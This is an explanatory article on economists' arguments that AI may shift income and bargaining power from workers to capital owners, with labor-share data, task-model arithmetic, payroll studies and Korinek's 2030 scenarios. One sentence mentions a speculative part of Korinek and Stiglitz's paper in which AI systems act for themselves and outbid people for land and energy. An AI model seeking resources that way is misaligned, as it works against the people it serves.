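# Acemoglu, Johnson, Korinek and Brynjolfsson on AI shifting power from labor to capital

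## How new technology divides income between workers and owners

Several leading economists argue that artificial intelligence could move income from workers to the owners of machines, software and other scarce assets. Workers would then lose bargaining power, and eventually political power, to those owners. The economists disagree about what to do. Some want companies to build a different kind of AI, and others want governments to prepare for machines that can replace most workers.

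The argument rests mainly on three works. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, examine who gains and who loses when machines become perfect substitutes for human labor in "Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment". The paper circulated in 2017 and was published in 2019. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argues in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" against building AI mainly to imitate people. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, argue in "Power and Progress", their 2023 history of technology, that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself. The first two works came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

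Korinek now works for Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude AI models. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026) gives his title as head of transformative AI economic studies. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) state that the views are their own and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. The paper's basic model is a standard one that other economists built earlier, so his employment matters less for the model than for his judgments about how fast AI will spread and what governments should do about it.

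### The labor share

The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the US share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure includes benefits and employers' contributions as well as wages. It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households.

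After the Second World War, labor's share stayed between 60 and 65 percent until it began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000. The share has therefore fallen about eleven points in 26 years, though the older number comes from a page that the bureau published in 2017, and later revisions may have changed it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts a share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the drop came before businesses had much modern AI to use.

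A second official measure gives a lower number. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees get less than half. This measure covers the whole economy and counts no self-employment income as pay, so its percentage is not directly comparable with the first.

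Neither of them is a measure of how much workers earn. That follows from an identity:

labor income = labor share × output

Workers can earn more even as their share of income shrinks, if output grows fast enough. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.2 percent while hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent.

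The record low in the labor share probably came too early to be an effect of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Based on the bureau's figures for the second quarter, the more likely cause is inflation, because pay did not keep up with prices. The labor share equals unit labor cost (the pay that goes into one unit of output) divided by the price of that unit. In the business sector, unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.2 percent that quarter, and prices at 7.4 percent. Over three months, that gap takes a little under one percentage point off the share, which is about the size of the fall from 53.7 percent in the first quarter to 52.8 percent in the second.

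Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, while unit labor costs fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. Unless the prices that businesses charge fell faster than unit labor costs, the labor share went down again, this time with productivity growth accounting for more of the decline, though one quarter is too little evidence to draw conclusions from.

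Economists have several explanations for the longer decline in workers' share of income, and more than one may be right. Hyatt (2026), in *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, lists the weakening of unions, the rise of China and technological change. Trade works partly by changing the mix of production. When labor-intensive factories close or move abroad, the remaining domestic production uses more capital per worker. Other economists stress market power. A company with few competitors can charge well above its costs and keep the difference as profit.

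Some of the decline may also come from measurement. Nobody can observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the business, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If a surgeon who owns a practice earns five times the average, most of that income therefore counts as capital income. If more high earners work for themselves, the measured labor share falls. The choice of price index also affects comparisons of pay with productivity. Since 2017 output per hour in the business sector has risen about 20 percent and real hourly pay about 9.5 percent, but roughly three points of that gap exist only because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produce.

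### The task model

To predict how AI in particular would affect the labor share, economists need a model of what machines do inside a business. They usually use one that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers from 2018 on. It divides jobs into tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Korinek and colleagues, who build on the same model, give reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples of tasks.

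Firms give a task to a machine when it produces more per dollar of rental cost than a person produces per dollar of wages. Better software, higher wages or cheaper computing can therefore shift tasks from workers to machines.

Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did before. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do more, or do something new, so that production still needs the person. The same program can do both. For example, a law firm may let a program review routine contracts alone and have a lawyer use it on the difficult ones. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues treat each contract review separately in their model.

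Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It replaces people with machines in some tasks, which lowers the demand for labor. It also makes production cheaper, so people can afford to buy more, which raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. Separately from automation, the creation of new kinds of tasks that require human skill also raises the demand for labor.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each with an equal share of spending. People do 60 of them and earn 60 percent of income. If machines take over six of those 60, people's share of income falls to 54 percent. Total wages then fall unless output grows by at least 11.1 percent, because 54 percent of 111.1 equals 60 percent of 100.

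| | Tasks people do | All tasks | Labor share | Output at which total wages stay at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 60% | 100 |
| Machines take over 6 tasks | 54 | 100 | 54% | 111.1 |
| 6 new human tasks appear | 60 | 106 | 56.6% | 106 |
| 15 new human tasks appear | 69 | 115 | 60% | 100 |

If people gain six new tasks to replace the six they lost, their share recovers only to 56.6 percent. They again do 60 tasks, but the total is now 106 because machines still do the six that were automated. Getting back to 60 percent takes 15 new tasks, or 2.5 for each one automated. Korinek and colleagues make this ratio of new tasks to automated ones one of the inputs that define a scenario for AI. It is among the hardest to guess, since nobody can list jobs that do not exist yet.

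Whether output grows by 11.1 percent depends on how much better the machines are than the people they replace, and on how many machines there are. If the machines do the six tasks at half the cost of human work at current wages, and the number of workers and the total stock of machines stay fixed, output rises by about 3.5 percent and total wages fall by almost 7 percent. To keep total wages level with the same number of workers and stock of machines, the machines would have to do the six tasks at around 15 percent of the human cost. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers therefore do the most harm to wages, because they displace people while barely lowering costs.

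The stock of machines grows over time, however, because automation makes capital scarce, which raises the return on it and draws in investment. In the standard models that Korinek and colleagues describe, firms can always build more machines, the return falls back to its usual level in the long run, and all the gains from productivity end up in wages. In the example, with the same machines at half the human cost, the return falls back to that level once capital has grown by about 38 percent. Output then rises by 20 percent and total wages by 8 percent. The same invention makes workers poorer in the first years and richer later, but the labor share is 54 percent in both periods, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them.

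This long-run result is the best reason for optimism that conventional economics offers, but it holds only if there is some work that only people can do. It also doesn't specify how long the long run is. Korinek and colleagues think capital adjusts too slowly for the result to hold by 2030, so owners would keep part of the gains in the meantime. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey by Philip Trammell and Korinek, therefore treats output growth, wage growth and the labor share as separate questions.

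The result also depends on the assumption of equal spending, which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one. This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch toward whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. At that value, a task whose cost halves takes about 30 percent less of total spending relative to the others, and spending shifts toward the work that people still do. If wages and the price of machines stay the same, the labor share in the example drops to about 55 percent instead of 54. With an elasticity above one, spending would shift toward the machines and the labor share would drop further. Published estimates lie on both sides of one, so it is uncertain how much automation hurts labor.

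### Rents and bargaining power

Korinek and colleagues use a version of the model that assumes competitive markets, so every task sells for what it costs to produce. No firm or union in the model can hold out for more, although many can in real economies.

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to bring an asset, skill or invention into use. If a drug company would have developed a medicine for a return of 10 percent and its patent lets it earn 40 percent, the difference is a rent. Workers can earn rents too. If a crane operator at a port would take the job for $60,000 a year and the union has won $110,000, the other $50,000 is a rent.

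The operators get that money because they have bargaining power, which means they can insist on a share of what is produced because production needs them. A few dozen of them can stop a port by staying home. Remote-controlled or self-driving cranes would weaken that threat, and may do so even if the employer never installs them. Once cranes that work without operators are on sale at a reasonable price, the union has to take them into account in its next wage claim. So automation can lower wages for tasks that people still do, which counting tasks would not reveal.

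A person's share of income is therefore distinct from their power. Suppose the port automates and pays each former operator $110,000 a year for life. Their income has not changed, but they can no longer strike. If a new owner or government wants to cut the payment, they can try to stop it only by suing or voting. Hospital cleaners, by contrast, earn little but have power when they organize, because a hospital cannot run for a week without them.

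The labor share is therefore at best a rough guide to workers' power. It can fall because prices jump, as in the spring of 2026, even if employers need workers as much as before. It can also stay level while most workers lose power, if a few highly paid specialists gain the income that everyone else loses. In Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap", people whom machines have replaced lack the power to improve their lot, however rich the economy around them. They would still have the vote, but the task model cannot show whether that is enough without the ability to withhold work. Acemoglu and Johnson turn to history to address that question.

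## Acemoglu, Johnson and Brynjolfsson on replacing workers or extending what they can do

### Power and Progress

In "Power and Progress", Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that when machines raise output per worker, employers want more workers and bid up their pay. They think this happens only if the technology raises what an additional worker would add to production and workers are strong enough to claim part of the gain.

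The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose a warehouse ships 10,000 parcels a day with 100 workers, then installs robots and ships 12,000 with 20 workers. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 600. But if the robots' speed limits output, a twenty-first worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Even where extra workers would add a lot, an employer who faces no union and no rival employer can keep most of what they produce.

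Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that engineers can usually develop a technology in several directions, and that people with money, status or political office choose the direction. Those people have often chosen machines that replace workers or let managers watch them. Surveillance can raise profits without raising output, because a company that pays extra so that people will work hard unwatched no longer needs to once it has cameras. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of Teleperformance, a call-center company whose AI in Colombia analyzes video from employees' homes and sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.

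Early British industrialization is one of the book's main cases. Inventors mechanized cotton spinning from the 1760s on, and the cheap yarn helped weavers, who still worked by hand and now had plenty to weave. Then factories took over weaving too. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. The mills mainly hired children and unmarried women, at low pay, because the work no longer required a weaver's skill. Workers could do little about it because unions were illegal until 1824, Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage in 1808, and few workers could vote. Wages and the labor share recovered later in the century, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to new tasks on the railways, in offices and in new manufacturing industries. "Power and Progress" gives unions and the wider franchise part of the credit.

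The historian E. P. Thompson told the weavers' story differently. Their pay began to fall while power looms were still rare. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, compared with some 200,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, the old apprenticeship rules no longer kept people out, and employers cut the weavers' rates. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument about bargaining power better than their argument about machines.

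The economic historian Robert Allen explains the whole period with little reference to power. By his estimates, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and wages 123 percent. In Allen's account, wages caught up once owners had invested enough of their profits in new capital, as in the long run of the task model. The timing partly supports him, since wages turned up around the 1840s, before working men in the towns got the vote in 1867 and unions got secure legal status in the 1870s. So the franchise can't have started the recovery, though it may have helped sustain it.

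British history also doesn't show whether people can defend their income by voting once nobody needs their work. Victorian workers were in the opposite position, since factories needed them long before most of them could vote.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that imitating people is the wrong goal for AI researchers, because a machine that matches human abilities is a substitute for the people who have them. Their work then becomes less valuable, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the machine.

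His next premise is that most economically useful knowledge used to be in people's heads. No one person could hold all the knowledge that even a medium-sized company needs, so it was spread over many people, and so was the power that came with it. An employer couldn't buy the knowledge outright either, because workers who quit took it with them. Once software contains the same knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and gather it in one place.

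Brynjolfsson uses the economic theory of incomplete contracts to connect knowledge to power. No contract covers everything that may happen at work, so whoever controls an asset that the others can't do without has more bargaining power when something unforeseen happens. If only one technician understands a refinery's control system, that technician can ask for higher pay and a say in how the refinery is run. If the company then trains a model on the technician's past repairs and the model does the job as well, the technician is no longer in a position to ask for either.

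The last premise is that concentrated wealth brings political power. People who lived on transfers, like the port's former crane operators, would then have little power to stop others from cutting those transfers, which is what makes the situation a trap. Brynjolfsson compares it with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and reneged.

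Two of these steps are weaker than the rest. Software is easy to copy, so if many companies sell equally good systems, competition will pass most of the gain on to customers and no owner will become very powerful. But the technician would still have lost the job, so workers can lose bargaining power without a few companies gaining it. Retired people are a counterexample to the political step, since they can't strike, yet pensions are among the hardest things for a democratic government to cut. But pensioners have allies in younger workers who expect a pension themselves, and no country has tried a similar arrangement for most working-age adults.

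Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and policy-makers all lean toward automation more than is good for society. Copying a human ability is a convenient project for technologists. A professor can give it to a graduate student knowing the task is possible and useful, because people already do it. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and labor is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Policy-makers tax income from work more heavily than income from capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

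Acemoglu and colleagues add a reason why a profitable machine can make the economy poorer. The crane operator's pay of $110,000 includes a rent of $50,000. A machine that does the same work for $90,000 a year saves the port $20,000, but it uses $90,000 of resources to replace labor worth $60,000 in its next best use. The operator loses $50,000, the port gains $20,000, and the other $30,000 is wasted. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents.

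Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value than automation. In his thought experiment, engineers in ancient Greece build machines to do all the work of their time, such as herding sheep, making clay pots and chanting for the sick. The Greeks then have endless leisure and as many pots as they want, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the value created since ancient Greece has come from new goods, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

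The example shows that new goods are worth more than cheaper old ones, but not that people have to make the new ones. The Greek machines can do only what Greeks already did, and Brynjolfsson's diagram of possible tasks has no place for new tasks that machines do alone. If the machines could also do research, they might have found antibiotics without any help. Augmentation would then be better only where adding a person to the machine improves the result. Suppose an AI system designs a drug worth $100 million alone and one worth $103 million with a chemist. The chemist is still useful, but no employer would pay more than $3 million for the help. If the chemist makes the design worse, augmentation destroys value. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which some teams of people and AI did worse than AI alone. So as AI improves, the case that augmentation creates more wealth gets weaker, even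 though there is more reason to worry about power.

Some of the essay is now out of date. Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that comforting a baby, crossing a cluttered forest and picking the ripest blueberry were difficult or impossible for machines, and that AI was bad at most of a radiologist's tasks apart from reading images. In a 2018 study, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks.

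### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories and find only one that is unambiguously pro-worker.

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
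| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics, which someone has to plan and install | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter, which lets a technician replace a lab test | Up for some, down for others | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A better tool can hurt the people who use it because it also lowers prices. If electricians get 25 percent more done per hour, and the lower price leads customers to order only 10 percent more cabling, the work takes 12 percent fewer hours. New tasks avoid this problem because they add work that nobody did before and require skills few people have yet. But they don't necessarily go to the workers whom machines displaced. After 1980, automation mostly removed production and clerical jobs, while much of the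 new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require a degree.

"Labor-augmenting" here is narrower than Brynjolfsson's "augmentation". A labor-augmenting tool makes people faster at what they already do. Brynjolfsson mainly means technology that lets people do things they never could before, which is closer to new task creation. Because the two terms are so easy to confuse, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced "augmentative" with "complementary" in the 2026 version of "Canaries".

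The categories are also hard to apply to real products. Acemoglu and colleagues praise Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results by camera. They criticize Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little in technology, and say they can't predict whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

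Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the definition. He argues that its two halves are in tension, because expertise commands high pay when it is scarce, and a tool that expands workers' capabilities makes expertise less scarce. He points out that education is expertise-leveling too. Universal schooling ended the premium that the few people who could read and write used to earn, and nobody calls it bad for workers. He also thinks the paper never clearly identifies a market failure like the one in pollution, where the price of fuel leaves out the damage.

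The paper contains part of an answer. It describes expertise-leveling as mixed for workers rather than bad, and new tasks can expand capabilities without cutting anyone's pay as long as few people already do them. The crane example is also the kind of market failure Gans asks for. It justifies discouraging one kind of automation, but doesn't show which AI products a government should promote.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had earlier made a more basic objection in *The Turing Transformation*, arguing that automating one person's task can raise another person's pay. In their model, a job consists of two tasks. Few people have the skill for the first, but anyone can do the second, so firms hire only skilled people, who do both. AI then takes over the first task.

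The effect of AI on workers depends on whose task it takes. Suppose only one of three workers is skilled. The skilled worker produces $100 a day and, being scarce, may earn all of it, while the other two earn $60 elsewhere. With AI, each of the three can spend the whole day on the second task and produce $150, of which $60 pays for the AI and $90 is left for wages. The skilled worker loses up to $10 a day and the others gain $30 each. If all three had already been skilled, they could only have lost, and the result would be a Turing Trap.

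Labor's share of what this industry produces has fallen from as much as 100 percent to 60 percent, although total pay is higher. All three workers now depend on the AI. If a single company supplies it and raises the price from $60 to $90 a day, they are back to the $60 they could earn elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues treat the price of AI as given, so they leave out the power that worries Brynjolfsson.

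Their main example is the taxi trade. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can find the way. By 2023, more than ten times as many Americans drove for Uber as had driven taxis and limousines in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that ride-hailing opened the work to millions, but they don't call it pro-worker, because it lowered taxi drivers' pay. They also note that self-driving taxis are spreading. These automate the driving itself, so the newcomers' gains may be temporary.

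### Evidence from payrolls

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" is the best-known attempt to see whether any of this has begun. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the payroll company ADP's monthly records for January 2021 to June 2026, covering a fixed set of US firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compare employment in these groups by age.

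They find no widespread job loss. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had, and base pay hardly changed.

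To separate replacement from assistance, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data on whether its model Claude does a task for the user or works on it with them in each conversation. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. This fits Brynjolfsson's argument that the kind of use matters, though the data cover only one company's product and mostly miss new kinds of work.

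Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points once they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That control may remove the effect of a separate problem in the graduate job market, or it may remove part of the effect of AI, since AI is good at what colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the smaller figure cannot be distinguished from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration.

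Government payroll records are consistent with ADP's. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which is odd if AI was the cause, since few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months.

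Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict "Canaries", because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed.

The most serious evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing young workers, the firms that use it should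 have cut back more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because firms that haven't adopted AI may also stop hiring, either in anticipation of it or because they lose business to competitors that use it. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

Humlum and Vestergaard also provide an early test of whether new tasks raise pay. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promote the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by less than 2 percent in either direction, and the researchers found no effect even among workers who had taken on new tasks. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who moved to a different occupation than for other employed workers, but too few moved to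 affect the average.

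## Korinek and Stiglitz on machines that can replace workers

Acemoglu, Johnson and Brynjolfsson want companies to build AI that still needs people, while Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens if machines replace people anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they argue that AI is more likely to substitute for labor than to assist it. They also criticize economists for saying that new technology can make everybody better off without explaining how. Much of the paper is about when AI could be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

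### Innovators' surplus and changes in wages

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two channels through which innovation raises inequality. The first is the surplus that innovators earn. Copying software costs almost nothing, but a patent or trade secret lets the owner charge for it. If only a few people can develop a comparable product, the owner earns a rent on top of the development costs. If many can, competition pushes the average rent toward zero, though a few developers still make fortunes while most earn little.

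The other channel is changes in wages and in the prices of land, capital and other inputs to production, which affect people who had no part in the invention. For example, AI that reads X-rays may lower radiologists' pay, while progress in AI has raised computer scientists' pay. Wages can change even if innovators earn nothing, because a free AI model can replace more workers than an expensive one.

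### Compensation as insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensating the losers can make the economy more efficient, because it provides the insurance that workers would have bought if they could. Economists often treat such compensation instead as a matter of fairness that somewhat reduces efficiency.

Suppose two people each earn $60,000, and AI will leave one with $40,000 and the other with $100,000. Before they know who will gain, both would sign a contract that makes the winner pay the loser $30,000, because most people prefer a certain $70,000 to an even chance of $40,000 or $100,000. The winner has no reason to sign after finding out.

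Real workers could never buy such insurance. They would have needed to buy it before anyone thought AI likely, since the premium rises with the risk. But insurers can't easily write a contract about an invention that nobody has described. The natural sellers would be the innovators, but they know more than workers about what is coming, and they would have little reason to work hard if they had promised away their profits. Korinek and Stiglitz say that politicians who oppose compensation in the name of the free market have not understood that an ideal free market would include this insurance.

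The argument justifies some compensation but doesn't settle the amount, because a contract that took the winner's whole gain would discourage innovation. It also relies on what people would have agreed to before they knew their place in the economy, so owners who already know theirs can object that they never agreed to such a contract.

### When machines are perfect substitutes

The basic model has one product, which firms make with capital and labor:

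Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. H and M are added together, so machines are perfect substitutes for people, which is what Korinek and Stiglitz mean by worker-replacing technology. Doubling all inputs doubles output. Markets are competitive, so each unit of labor, human or machine, earns what one more unit would add to output.

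Under these assumptions, one more machine moves income from labor to capital one for one. The machine's owner receives everything that the machine adds to output, so nothing is left over for anyone else. But the machine also makes labor more plentiful compared with capital, which lowers the wage and raises the return on capital. Capital's gain must therefore equal the loss of the labor that was already there. In symbols, payments to labor and capital add up to output:

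(H + M)F<sub>L</sub> + K F<sub>K</sub> = F

F<sub>L</sub> is the wage and F<sub>K</sub> the return on capital. Differentiating both sides with respect to M and canceling F<sub>L</sub> gives

(H + M)F<sub>LL</sub> + K F<sub>KL</sub> = 0

The first term is the fall in the existing wage bill, and the second is the rise in capital income.

As an example, take Y = K<sup>0.4</sup>(H + M)<sup>0.6</sup>, with 100 units of capital and 100 people.

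| | Output | Human pay | Machine income | Capital income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 machines added | 105.9 | 57.8 | 5.8 | 42.4 | 54.5% |
| Capital then grows to 110 | 110 | 60 | 6 | 44 | 54.5% |

The first machine adds about 0.6 to output, all of which goes to its owner, and moves another 0.24 from people to the owners of capital. After ten machines, people have lost 2.2 and the owners of capital have gained 2.4. The other 0.2 comes from the owners of the earlier machines, who also earn less as more are added.

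Once capital has also grown by 10 percent, there is as much of it per unit of labor as before, and human pay returns to 60. In the task model, wages eventually rose above their starting point because people still did some work that machines could not, but here they only return to it. If capital and total labor both grew tenfold, output would be 1,000 and people would still earn 60, or 6 percent of it. Workers would be no poorer, but firms would hardly need them. The recovery in pay may also be slow, since Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which capital takes decades to catch up.

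Wages fall permanently if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose 10 of the 40 that goes to capital in the example is rent on land. Machines then become so cheap that companies add 900 of them to the 100 people and build equipment until its return falls back to its old level. Output rises to about 720, but human pay falls from 60 to 43 because each worker, human or machine, has less land to work with. Landowners' income rises from 10 to 72 because competitors can build more machines and equipment but can't make more land.

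The landowners gain far more than the workers lose, and a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore conclude that governments could compensate the workers without discouraging production. Workers may need compensation even if their wages don't fall, because richer people can outbid them for housing near city centers.

Korinek and Stiglitz mostly leave aside the political question of whether governments would do it. But they point out that early industrialists had an interest in public schooling because they needed skilled workers, and that owners of sufficiently smart machines may have no such interest. They also share Brynjolfsson's concern that the winners could use their wealth to resist redistribution. In a more speculative part of the paper, they consider AI systems that act for themselves and outbid people for land and energy.

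### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues tried to quantify this for the United States in three scenarios published in September 2026. In the scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers, and not others, such as construction. Each scenario is a set of assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with or do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces people and how many new tasks appear. Further assumptions cover how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly the growing occupations hire. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

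| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks now done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage* | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations* | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations* | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
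| Capital income* | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Compared with the same year without AI.

Average wages hold up because people still do the physical work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead, and they need more construction workers. In the extreme scenario, those workers are like the landowners in the Korinek and Stiglitz model, because they supply something that machines can't. They would lose that position if robots became capable enough, but the scenarios exclude rapid progress in robotics.

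The supply of capital matters too, because its owners keep part of the gains until investment catches up. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grew only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 9.2 percent below its path without AI instead of 9.7 percent above. With unlimited capital at the old return, the wage would end up 30.1 percent above that path. They admit that 3 percent is higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply, but argue that companies finance computing on world markets and can build it within a year or two. If that is too optimistic, workers will do worse than in the table.

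The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive wages also depends on pay adjusting slowly. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If their pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

The model leaves out politics, recessions and financial crises. It doesn't follow individuals, so a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, which more than one economist who reviewed a draft thought too cautious. According to Anthropic, some reviewers also doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme case as a thought experiment.

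### What total labor income hides

Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Workers get about 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, their share today. The economist Alex Tabarrok emphasizes this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that the modest scenario is the only one in which workers as a group would need a net transfer to be as well off as without AI.

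But within that total, a large amount of income shifts from some workers to others. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations as a group earn 31 percent less than without AI, and the other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive workers' income would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. They say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

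Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. He argues that much of the adjustment can happen without anyone changing occupation, because accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, though he concedes that this will not do much by 2030. He also notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Neither is a close parallel, because displaced workers might need support for years, while the American payments were temporary and the British one happened once. The British case is also a poor reason for confidence, since Parliament compensated the owners, who had political influence, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

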